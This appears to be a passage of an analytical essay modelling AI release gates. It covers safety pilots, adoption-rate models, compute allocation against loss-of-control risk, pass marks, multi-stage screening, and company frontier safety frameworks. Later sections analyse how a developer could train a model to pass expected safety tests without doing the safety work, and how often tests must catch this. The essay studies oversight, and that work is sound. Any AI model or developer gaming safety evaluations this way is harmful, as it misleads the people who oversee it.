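In the running example, releasing the model is worthwhile even if the pilot fails, so the right to withhold it has no value. To see when that right matters, let the harm from a flawed release be 12,000 instead of 6,000, and let the developer bear all of it (λ = 1). An unprotected release then causes 1,200 of expected harm and is worth −200. A release after a programme that works causes 240, so with the programme's cost of 100 it is worth

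1,000 − 240 − 100 = 660

| Plan | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Release with no safety work | −200 |
| Full programme without a pilot, then release | 84 |
| Pilot, programme if it succeeds, release either way | 134 |
| Pilot, programme if it succeeds, otherwise withhold | 254 |

The right to withhold is worth 120, because it avoids a loss of 200 in the 60% of cases where the pilot fails. With that right, the pilot adds 170 to the best plan without one, compared with 50 if the developer must release whatever happens. Without a pilot, the right adds nothing (assuming that the full programme gives no sign of whether it has worked), since the developer would never know when to use it.

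A developer with a lower λ would not use the right. It releases after a failed pilot if 1,000 exceeds 1,200λ, so it withholds only if λ is above 0.83. At λ = 0.5, it expects to gain 400 from a release that leaves everyone combined 200 worse off. A gatekeeper that can block the release therefore protects the 120, provided it learns that the pilot failed.

The calculation treats withholding as permanent, which understates its value. If a developer could follow a failed pilot with a second method that had the same costs and chances as the first, the plan would be worth 406 before subtracting the cost of the delay.

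### Does the news come with time or through use?

So far the developer has learned about the safety method. It may also learn how much harm the model does, and the case for a slow release depends on how that information arrives.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology has become more capable.

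A sector should switch when the extra output it gains today exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss depends on how likely people think a disaster is, how soon it would arrive, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the size of the damage. Each year without a disaster makes people think one is less likely, so sectors should switch one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

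In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot go back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

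With growth of 3.8% it should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the potential damage grow faster, and a delay gives up less because most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result depends on the damage being large, and faster growth calls for faster adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt a new technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order, because they may risk least in the sectors where the public risks most. A tax set separately for each sector can correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman show that where such a tax is impractical, a "regulatory sandbox" can still help. Sectors with low potential damage are free to adopt the technology, while the rest must wait until it has a track record. A developer could do something similar by opening a model to low-risk uses first.

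Their case for patience depends on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also suggest that society may learn more if a few sectors try the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes this assumption. In its two-period model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use in the first period makes them more likely to discover it before the second. Gans compares this with "lab learning", where tests can reveal the harm without any adoption.

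An example with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 0.9 of the first, and laboratory tests detect harm 80% of the time. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for two estimates of the chance that AI is harmful.

| How harm comes to light | Can adoption be reversed? | 25% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
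| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It does not | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 78% | 46% |
| Through laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Through laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

(The table works from the model's payoffs, because two of the formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain slips.)

At a 35% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.05 on average in the first period. But it has a 65% chance of proving harmless and bringing a benefit worth 0.9 in the second period, and if it proves harmful, society stops. Adopting to find out is therefore worth 0.535 overall. If society can't stop, it should adopt less. An optimistic society then adopts more slowly than it would if there were nothing to learn, while a mildly pessimistic one still adopts a little to get the information. When adoption is permanent and tests can find the harm, it is best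 to wait for the test results.

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice therefore conflicts less with Gans's than it seems to. The two apply to different kinds of technology, and the same AI model may count as either kind, depending on the harm and the form of release. Gans notes that society already tests drugs and buildings before use, but that laboratory tests reveal only direct effects. They would probably miss how pupils change their study habits once they all have a chatbot, or how a social media algorithm changes behaviour over several years. Tests before release seem better suited to questions about the model itself, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack.

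Learning through use also requires harms that are small enough to survive. In Gans's model, damage accumulates with use and stops when use stops. The hidden flaw in the running example causes a loss of 6,000 in one event, so a developer that waited for it to appear would learn of it only by causing the harm the safety work was meant to prevent. Being able to revoke access afterwards would be little help. For frequent minor harms, a hosted release to a limited group fits Gans's conditions quite well, but a release of weights does not, because the developer can't reverse it.

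Waiting does not produce information by itself. If nobody tests a withheld model, the estimated chance of harm should be the same at the end of the delay as at the start. Gans therefore pairs any policy of delay with measures to ensure that learning happens.

### When to spend on safety, and whose computing power to use

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan asks when the laboratory should put computing power into safety research and which of the other two uses should give it up. Over 18 months, the laboratory's AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The danger, a permanent loss of human control, grows with capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the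 same proportion.

Initially, half of the computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. Gan takes that probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator may then move computing power into safety as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth. If all of the extra computing power comes from customers, the results are as follows.

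| Rule | Share of computing power for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three rules, so timing alone accounts for nearly seven percentage points. Knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the danger, but little danger remains near the end. Customers also lose less when the spending comes early, because the system they go without is smaller and less capable.

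Better tools may make later safety research more productive, but in Gan's model, increasing its share relative to that of customers could be best only if its productivity rose more than about threefold over the period. Uncertainty about how well safety research works is also a weak reason to wait. Gan tested a range of assumptions about this and compared a regulator that fixes constant shares in advance with one that knows how well the research works. At this budget, fixing the shares adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk, unless safety work also speeds up capability research, in which case the added risk can reach 5.9 points.

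The extra computing power could instead come from capability research. That slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so each unit reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But it also delays the end of capability research, which would free up half of the computing power. Taking the extra computing power from capability research is the smaller sacrifice only if customers could then use less than 63.5% of the total. Above that share, customers lose so much from the delay that it is better to take the computing power from them now.

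The answer depends on the size of the sacrifice and on the share of computing power that research uses at the outset. Each further cut to customers' services hurts them more than the last, and beyond about 30% of those services, slowing capability research does less harm, whatever customers could use later. Research should also bear the sacrifice if it starts with more than 64% of the computing power. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, according to which at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so research alone may account for less than 64%.

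The fall from 75% to 51% comes from an assumed scenario and is not an estimate of real risk. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40%, which is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the model was bound to find safety research effective. With a starting probability of 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. The size of the benefit depends on these figures more than the case for spending early does. That case rests mainly on the fact that knowledge protects only against dangers still to come.

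Gan also assumes that a regulator can observe how the laboratory uses its computing power and enforce the shares. Gan acknowledges that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. A laboratory that relabelled some of its capability research as safety work could meet the required share while getting much less protection than the model predicts.

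## How a gate screens, in one stage and in two

Suppose for now that the gatekeeper can verify everything a developer spends on safety and everything the work achieves, and can block a release. Take a developer with a λ of 0.1 whose pilot has just succeeded. Left to itself, it declines the full programme, which would save it 48 and cost 100. If it cannot release the model without the programme, it compares keeping the model back, which is worth nothing, with

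1,000 − 0.1 × 120 − 100 = 888

and runs the programme.

The gate works because it makes the 1,000 from the release depend on the safety work, so λ hardly matters. Even a developer that bore none of the harm would comply, because it would still gain 900. But the gate also lets a gatekeeper demand work that costs more than the harm it prevents. The developer in the example would pay up to 988 to pass, although the programme prevents only 480 of harm.

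### Who invests and who gives up

*Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* analyzes how a pass mark affects candidates who start at different levels of quality but value passing equally. The cost of improving rises with the square of the improvement, so improving is worthwhile only up to a limit. Suppose that limit is 10 points and the pass mark is 60. Candidates who start at 60 or above pass without improving. Those who start between 50 and 60 improve to exactly 60. Those below 50 stay where they are and fail. Nobody improves beyond 60, because a higher score brings no further benefit.

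A pass mark at a release gate therefore produces no margin of safety. A developer whose model is already at the mark has no reason to make it safer, and one that has to improve its model to pass will stop at the mark.

The gatekeeper should set the mark above its own bar, the quality at which it is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Suppose its bar is 50, and each point above that is worth the same to it. Raising the mark by a point gains a point from everyone who improves to reach it, but the weakest candidates who would have met the old mark now give up. If there are equally many candidates at every level of quality, the two effects balance at a mark of 60. Better candidates are usually rarer, so raising the mark makes more candidates give up relative to the number who improve, and the best mark lies between 50 and 60.

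A gatekeeper that is willing to accept any candidate at 50 or above, but sets the pass mark at 60, must be prepared to reject a candidate at 55. Otherwise candidates would stop improving at 50. For a gatekeeper that would give in, the paper proposes an independent tester with the same aims, who fixes a test in advance and tells the gatekeeper only whether to accept each candidate. This gives the same outcome as if the gatekeeper had committed itself to the pass mark.

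Under a graded rule, the chance of passing might rise from 80% at 60 points to 100% at 70. This would give candidates above 60 a reason to improve, but it would also reject some who had paid to improve, and the poorer odds would make others give up. The paper proves that the losses always outweigh the gains if, starting from the weakest candidate who could afford to reach the gatekeeper's bar, candidates become no more common as quality rises.

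If improvement becomes more expensive, the best mark falls towards the gatekeeper's own bar and more weak candidates give up. Candidates just below the mark gain, because the lower mark saves them more than the higher costs add. Conversely, if AI systems make safety research much cheaper, as Anthropic's experiments suggest they may, pass marks should rise. The mark should also be higher if the gatekeeper can accept only a limited number of candidates, and lower if it counts the candidates' costs as a loss to society.

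Several of the paper's assumptions fit AI badly. Its gatekeeper can't fine or pay anyone, and its candidates care only about passing, whereas a developer with a positive λ also gains something from a safer model. The gatekeeper values each extra point of quality equally, which is doubtful when the worst models could do most of the damage. It also knows how quality varies across a large population, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Having so few may help, because a gatekeeper might be able to learn where each one starts. It would then do best to set each developer its own pass mark, requiring the largest improvement that developer would make in order to pass. However, this would penalise developers that start out safer.

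The most serious mismatch is that the paper assumes gradual improvement, while a safety programme may achieve nothing until spending reaches a minimum. The optimality proof doesn't cover that case. The pattern of behaviour should still hold, though, because it requires only that passing is valuable and that exceeding the mark brings no further benefit.

### What the gatekeeper should require

The strictest requirement is not the best one in the running example. The table starts before the pilot, again with a λ of 0.1, and shows what the developer does under five rules and what the result is worth to everyone combined.

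| Condition for release | What the developer does | Net value to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Releases at once | 400 |
| Spend 50 on safety | Spends 50, releases | 350 |
| Run the full programme, whether or not the method works | Skips the pilot, spends 100, releases | 492 |
| Run a programme that works | Runs the pilot, then the programme if it succeeds; otherwise withholds | 302 |
| Run the pilot, and the programme if it succeeds | Runs the pilot, then the programme if it succeeds; releases either way | 542 |

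A mark of 50, set as a compromise between no safety work and the full programme, is less than the 100 the programme needs to have any effect. The developer spends the 50, passes the gate and releases a model with the same 10% chance of a flaw, so everyone combined is 50 worse off than with no gate. A mark above 100 would also waste money, because in the example spending beyond 100 adds no protection.

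Requiring the full programme in every case produces safety, but it removes the reason to run a pilot, because the developer must pay the 100 whatever the pilot shows.

When a flawed release does 6,000 of damage, requiring a programme that works is worse than having no gate, because it blocks releases that are worth 400 to everyone even without protection. If the damage were more than about 7,100, this strict rule would beat having no gate, and above 10,000 it would be the best of the five. A gatekeeper therefore needs to estimate the harm before deciding how strict to be.

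The last rule in the table is the best one here, but under it the developer would prefer the pilot to fail. Before the cost of the pilot, the developer ends up with 888 if the pilot succeeds and 940 if it fails. The gatekeeper therefore has to verify that the pilot was a serious attempt.

A fixed requirement can also stop small developers from releasing anything. For example, a small developer might have a release worth 80 and the same 10% chance of a flaw, which would do 200 of harm. Releasing without protection would have a net expected value of 60 to society, but the developer won't pay 100 to pass the gate for a release worth only 80.

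### When a second test makes selection worse

The calculations above assume that the gatekeeper measures safety without error. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) shows that when the test is noisy, adding a second test can make screening worse.

In their example, a government has enough preventive medicine for 5% of the population and wants to give it to the people at highest risk. Risk runs from 0 to 100, with equally many people at every level. A simple test measures each person's risk with an error of up to 25 points in either direction, and the government treats the 5% with the highest scores. It then adds a second test, with errors of up to 20 points, for the 10% who scored highest on the first, and treats the half of them who score highest on the second. The people it treats now have a lower average risk than when it used the first test alone.

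The reason is the first pass score. With a single test, the pass score is about 103, and nobody whose true risk is below 78 can reach it, however lucky they are. To leave enough people for a second test, the government has to lower the first pass score to about 93, which Lagziel and Lehrer call "self-induced slack". Someone with a true risk of 75 now has roughly a 2% chance of passing both tests. The second test is also less able to tell people apart, because those who reach it are so alike that even its smaller errors are large compared with the differences between them.

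Their main theorem generalises the example. For any distributions of quality and test errors, both within fixed limits, one test selects better than two tests with the same kind of error and the same pass score if the gatekeeper accepts a small enough share of candidates. "Better" here means first-order stochastic dominance, so for any level of quality, the share of accepted candidates who exceed it is at least as large with one test as with two. A further result extends this to a second test that is much more accurate than the first, provided that the second test rejects a substantial share of the candidates who reach it but does not account for nearly all rejections.

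The loss can be small. In the medicine example, the average risk of those treated falls from 92.5 to 92.2, while a perfect test would give 97.5. If only 3% of the population get the medicine and 6% take the second test, the average falls from 94.2 to 93.5. The loss arises only because the government disregards the first score once someone has passed. If it combined both scores, the second test could not make the selection worse, because the government could ignore the second score. The easiest precaution for anyone running a gate in stages is to carry the early results forward to the final decision.

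The result reverses when the gatekeeper accepts most candidates. In the medicine example, two tests are better than one if there is enough medicine for more than about 70% of people. Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that a long series of lenient tests approaches perfect selection. To find the best 5%, a gatekeeper could reject the lowest-scoring tenth of the remaining candidates about 28 times. This works only if the errors are independent from one test to the next. Errors in AI evaluations are probably far from independent, since tests for the same behaviour that use similar methods will tend to miss the same things.

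A release gate normally has no quota. If the gatekeeper adds a second test and keeps the first test's pass mark unchanged, fewer models pass and those that do are safer on average, but the gate also rejects more safe models. The danger is that evaluators may relax the first test because another will follow. A company that needs to launch a certain number of products each year has something close to a quota, which gives it a reason to relax the first test. The same reasoning applies when two reviewers must both approve a model, even if they work at the same time.

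### Release or test, then approve or withdraw

Besides repeating a measurement, a second stage can provide information about a harm that neither the developer nor the regulator understands at the outset. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use it this way in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

Their model has two periods, one developer and N households. Each user benefits from the AI system, and each additional user adds to a harm that falls on all the households. The developer bears no more of this harm than a single household does, so its λ is at most 1/(N + 1), which is practically zero. The developer also expects less harm than the regulator does. Before a general release, it can run a beta test by releasing the system to a limited group of users to see what happens. It can withdraw any first-period release in the second period.

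The best policy has two stages. If the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise, it permits a beta test with a limited number of users. In the second period, it uses the test results to revise its estimate of the harm, then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The size of the test is a compromise, because test users cause harm too. If κ is the number of users that makes learning certain, a test with μ users reveals the harm with probability (μ/κ)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1, so that the first users teach the most. The best size is

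μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ is the expected gain per user from being able to decide with the test results in hand, divided by the expected loss from each test user now, with an adjustment for how much the second period counts. Suppose there are a million households, 100,000 users would make learning certain, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1. The regulator should then allow 25,000 test users, which gives an even chance of learning the answer. If Λ is half as large, it should allow only 6,250. A developer left to itself would test on more people than this, if it tested at all, because it ignores most of the harm.

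The policy reaches the social optimum because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. An optimistic developer always wants to sell at least as many licences as the regulator allows, so the limit alone determines how many it sells.

The effect of a tax on realised harm does depend on the developer's beliefs. A developer that must pay for all the damage makes the right decisions if it agrees with the regulator about the risks, but an optimist expects to pay less. In the running example, suppose a developer with a λ of 1 thinks flaws are only a fifth as likely as they really are (2% without the programme and 0.4% with it). After a successful pilot, it expects the programme to save 96, so it declines to spend 100, as would a developer with accurate beliefs and a λ of 0.2.

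The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this tax must still correct for the developer's optimism, including about what the beta test will reveal. Since a more pessimistic developer would pay less, every developer would claim to be pessimistic. A tax that took all revenue from any developer that exceeded the permitted number of users would work, but it would have the same effect as the limit itself.

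Limited liability weakens a tax on realised harm even when everyone agrees about the risks. If the developer in the running example can lose no more than the 1,000 it earns from the release, the programme saves the developer only 80, and the developer again declines to fund it. The two-stage policy still works.

"Social optimum" here means the best outcome by the regulator's own estimate of the harm. If that estimate is wrong, the policy enforces the wrong outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that a tax on realised harm performs well when developers know much more than regulators and the two do not disagree much.

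The model also makes testing look easier than it is. In the model, everyone sees the results of the beta test, so a developer can't hide them. Harm in the model grows in proportion to the number of users, which fits misinformation better than a flaw that a single attacker could exploit. A test among trusted customers would reveal little about what criminals would do with the same system. The model also leaves out any fixed cost of testing, such as the pilot's cost of 10 in the running example. With such a cost, some systems would be neither tested nor released.

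Guerreiro and colleagues' paper is weakest on irreversible releases. For these, they give the second period no weight and conclude that the regulator should allow systems with a positive expected benefit and forbid the rest. But the second period is when test results would be useful. In the main model, the regulator can safely skip the beta test for a promising system because the full release is itself a reversible test. A release with downloadable weights can't be reversed, so the regulator would often have reason to test first even when the expected benefit was positive, just as McDonald and Siegel's firm has reason to wait.

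### Company safety frameworks as gates

AI companies describe their own gates in published safety frameworks. Most of these gates also have two stages. The company tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and must put safeguards in place if the result crosses a threshold. The table compares the cyberattack thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026 with the responses set out in the frameworks.

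| Framework | What triggers action | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes obstacles to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | A list of potential safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | A halt to further development |
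| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Measures that the company may take |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold | Nothing specified for cyberattacks |

An AI model can pass these gates either by lacking the dangerous capability or by having adequate safeguards, whereas a candidate in Lagziel and Lehrer's model must pass both tests. This is sensible, since a harmless model needs no safeguards, but it means that an error in either check can let a dangerous model through. Suppose the capability test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, reviewers wrongly approve inadequate safeguards 10% of the time, and the two errors are independent. A dangerous model with inadequate safeguards then gets through 19% of the time. If it had to pass both checks, it would get through 1% of the time.

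The safeguards stage is also the less precise of the two. Companies say roughly when a model must go through it but say little about what the model needs to pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The best companies scored 50% for describing their capability thresholds in words. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can get around a model's refusals. None showed convincingly that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within the limits it had set.

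Few companies commit firmly to holding a model back. Four of the twelve companies scored 50%, the highest score, for a policy of halting when safeguards prove insufficient, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

- OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level but did not cover the withdrawal of models already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, with weaker language about releases.
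- Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat, so a model that merely matched a dangerous rival would not count.
- xAI said only that it might shut a system down temporarily.

The frameworks scored much better on procedure. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to proceed. Readers can often find out who makes that decision, but not what evidence would require them to stop.

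Stelling and colleagues rated companies' documents, not their behaviour, so a careful company that writes little down scores badly. They scored firm promises above phrases like "may consider", which is right for a gate because a pass mark changes what developers do only if they expect it to be applied. Some of the ratings are also out of date. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

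Two models released in April 2026 show that whether a model triggers a developer's safety policy depends on the policy's written thresholds as well as the model's capabilities. Anterola and colleagues compare the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 out of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards, started an access programme for trusted users and published the results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 out of 10 attempts but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold.

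Anterola and colleagues present this as a case for common thresholds. Yet Anthropic restricted access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of a company choosing to run a beta test. So the model without a formal gate had the more restricted release. A written threshold was evidently not necessary for caution, but it would have made the decision more predictable, since nobody outside Anthropic could have known from its policy that the company would hold the model back.

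The test results are also uncertain. With ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by at least as much as 2 against 6 about one time in six by chance. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 3 out of 10. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards if a model completes even one attack in a fixed number of attempts. They would also fix the computing budget, because models succeed more often when they can use more computation. The rule is simple and hard to dispute, but ten attempts would be too few to apply it reliably, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten.

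A threshold defined in words can be as hard to apply as one defined by a score. Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological or chemical weapons refers to "significant" help for capable teams. In April 2026 the company said that many models already met that description if it was taken literally. It concluded that its Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording. The judgment may well be right, but a developer that interprets the threshold after seeing its own result is not bound by it in the way the theory requires.

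The hardest test of a company gate so far came in August 2026, with OpenAI's next model, Astra. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and was pausing work and slowing the model down. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the company's plans to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, which called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI had released Astra by 4 September,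 about a month after the pause, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

The threshold led OpenAI to pause, as its framework said it would, and to accept a considerable running cost before the release. A pass mark should have this effect when a valuable release depends on it. But OpenAI was both developer and gatekeeper. It measured the capability, decided which safeguards were sufficient and, as Constantin reported, was rewriting the framework while the release was on hold.

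## When the gate cannot see the investment

An outside gatekeeper usually gets a file of test results and has to judge whether real safety work produced them. The calculations in the previous section assumed it could always tell. If it can't, the developer in the running example can imitate the results of safety work without doing it.

Suppose imitation costs 20. The developer trains the model to do well on the tests it expects and writes up the results as if it had run the full programme. The chance of a flaw stays at 10%. After a successful pilot, a developer with a λ of 0.1 compares

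real work: 1,000 − 0.1 × 120 − 100 = 888

undetected imitation: 1,000 − 0.1 × 600 − 20 = 920

and imitates. Everyone combined then gains 380, against 780 from real work and 400 from a release with no gate at all. A gate that imitation always passes is slightly worse than useless for this developer.

The gate helps with a few other developers, those with a λ between about 0.17 and 0.21. Imitation costs 80 less than the real programme but adds 480λ to the developer's expected damage, so a developer with a λ above about 0.17 does the real work even if nobody can check. Without a gate, the threshold would be 0.21, because a developer that skipped the work would not have to pay to imitate it.

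### How often the test must catch imitation

If imitation passes the test with probability s and failing forfeits the release, imitation is worth 940s − 20. Real work is better as long as s is below about 96.6%, so the test has to catch only about 3.4% of imitations. That threshold is 32/940, because imitation that passes is worth 32 more than real work and failing forfeits a release worth 940.

Most gates penalize failure less severely. Suppose a developer that fails can still do the real work and release the model, after a delay that costs it 50. Being caught then leaves it with 888 − 50 − 20 = 818, which is 102 less than undetected imitation. To deter imitation, the test must catch at least 32/102, or about 31%, of attempts. Letting the developer try imitation again after each failure doesn't change this figure, provided the chance of being caught is the same each time, because a developer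 that doesn't gain from trying imitation once has no reason to try it again after failing.

The harsher penalty, a permanent ban, looks much better, but the gatekeeper may not be willing to carry it out. Once the gatekeeper has caught the developer, running the real programme and then releasing would still be worth 730 to everyone, even with the delay, and a ban would give up that value. A developer that expects the gatekeeper to relent will treat the penalty as a delay, and the relevant figure goes back to 31%.

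The threat of forfeiting a release also deters imitation less when the release is worth less. For a release worth 200 instead of 1,000, the test would have to catch about 23% of imitations. A test that sometimes fails honest developers also makes honesty less rewarding, so the gap between the share of imitations it catches and the share of real programmes it rejects matters more than either rate alone. If it rejects 10% of real programmes in the main example, and failing forfeits the release, it must catch about 14% of imitations.

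Even 31% may be harder to reach than it sounds, because s depends on the developer as well as the test. The developer designs its imitation with the test in mind, so a test that would catch most careless imitations may catch almost none from a developer that has practised on it.

### A pilot result that only the developer knows

The best rule in the previous section, worth 542 to everyone, required the full programme only if the pilot succeeded. The developer is usually the first to learn the pilot's result and may be the only one to know it.

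A developer whose pilot succeeded can report that the method failed. The rule then lets it release the model as it is, for 940 instead of 888. This lie requires only a disappointing report, with no imitation, and disappointing results are common in research. If every developer lies, the rule is worth 390, because the pilot costs 10 and changes nothing.

| Temptation at λ = 0.1 | Gain if undetected | Must catch, if failing forfeits the release | Must catch, if failing means a delay and then real work |
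| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the full programme | 32 | 3.4% | 31% |
| Reporting that a successful pilot failed | 52 | 5.5% | 51% |

A stricter rule reverses the temptation and needs a much better test than a lenient one. If the gatekeeper allows a release only after a programme that works, a developer whose pilot failed gains nothing by admitting it and is tempted to imitate a working programme. Imitation costs 20 and brings in 940 if it passes, so it is worth trying unless the test catches about 98% of attempts.

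The gatekeeper could instead make the two reports equally attractive to the developer. If every reported failure led to a delay that set the developer back by 52, the developer would gain nothing by lying. Honest developers would also face the delay in the 60% of cases where the pilot really fails, an average loss of about 31 across all cases. The rule would still be worth 511, compared with 492 for requiring the full programme every time. The delay makes only the report trustworthy, so the gatekeeper must still check the pilot and the programme.

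### Paying for what can be measured

A developer that imitates safety work produces the evidence without doing the work. A gate can also distort honest work by drawing it towards whatever the test measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate both problems with examples from schools. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

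In the model, a worker divides attention between several tasks and an employer can reward only the measured ones. Take two tasks that compete for the same attention. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best reward for a unit of the measured task is

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer, and k is how much of the unmeasured task the worker drops for each extra unit of the measured one. If both are worth 1 and k is a half, the reward should be a half. If k is greater than 1, the employer should penalise the measured task, although it is useful. If the tasks support each other, k is negative and the reward should exceed B₁. A worker who dislikes risk should get a weaker incentive still when the measurement is noisy.

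Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for the work that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not his attention to detail, on a job that is worthless without attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all his effort into being punctual. With a fixed fee, he is still willing to do a reasonable amount of work and has no reason not to divide it as the homeowner prefers. The fixed fee is the best contract even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

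This is an argument against gates that rely on a few benchmark scores, if the same engineers would otherwise be looking for dangers that no benchmark covers. It doesn't count against gates in general, because it assumes a builder who does decent work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom get this by assuming that people enjoy working up to a point. The closest equivalent for a developer is λ, along with whatever its staff care about for their own reasons. At a λ of 0.1, the developer in the running example does no safety work without a gate, so the work that a gate can measure may be all that anyone can get.

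Whether a developer funds unmeasured work depends heavily on whether that work competes with measured work or supports it. In the running example, the two support each other. Suppose the full programme costs 100 and the gatekeeper can verify 60 of that, all spent on real parts of the programme. The developer has to spend the 60 anyway. Spending the other 40 would complete the programme and save the developer 48 in expected damage, so it will fund the rest voluntarily. At a λ of 0.1, the gatekeeper needs to verify more than 52, so that the remaining cost is below 48. The mark of 50 in the previous section fell just short of this.

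Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies when the tasks do compete. The employer can restrict the activities that draw attention away from the unmeasured task. It can also divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for steadier pay. They find that the two jobs should differ as much as possible in how easily they can be measured, even if the two people have identical abilities. For AI, that would mean holding the developer to the measured tests while a separate team searches for unexpected dangers, with funding that doesn't depend on its results. The developer would still have to give that team proper access to the model, and access is also hard to measure.

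### Tests that invite improvement or manipulation

As the previous section explained, a pass mark works well when candidates really improve. If they can only fake a higher score, the gatekeeper should set the mark differently. Suppose a gatekeeper cares only whether a candidate's true quality is at least 50, and every candidate is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points to pass. If the gains are real, the mark should be 50, because candidates who start between 40 and 50 will improve to 50. If the gains are fake, a mark of 50 lets in candidates whose true quality is as low as 40. A mark of 60 keeps out everyone below 50, and candidates at 50 or above can still pass, by exaggerating if they need to.

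*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) extends this to candidates who must meet two criteria, which makes the order of the tests important. In its example, a bank must meet one standard for liquidity (how easily it could raise cash) and another for leverage (how much it relies on borrowing). If the liquidity test comes first, the bank can buy extra liquid assets to pass it, then sell them to improve its leverage for the second test. It passes both tests without meeting both standards at once. The regulator can prevent this by applying the tests together.

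Qiu and Shan show that when candidates really improve, the gatekeeper should set the tests at its true criteria and give them together. Everyone who passes then meets both criteria. Giving the tests one at a time in a random order can do as well under mild conditions, because a candidate who prepares for only one test risks facing the other first.

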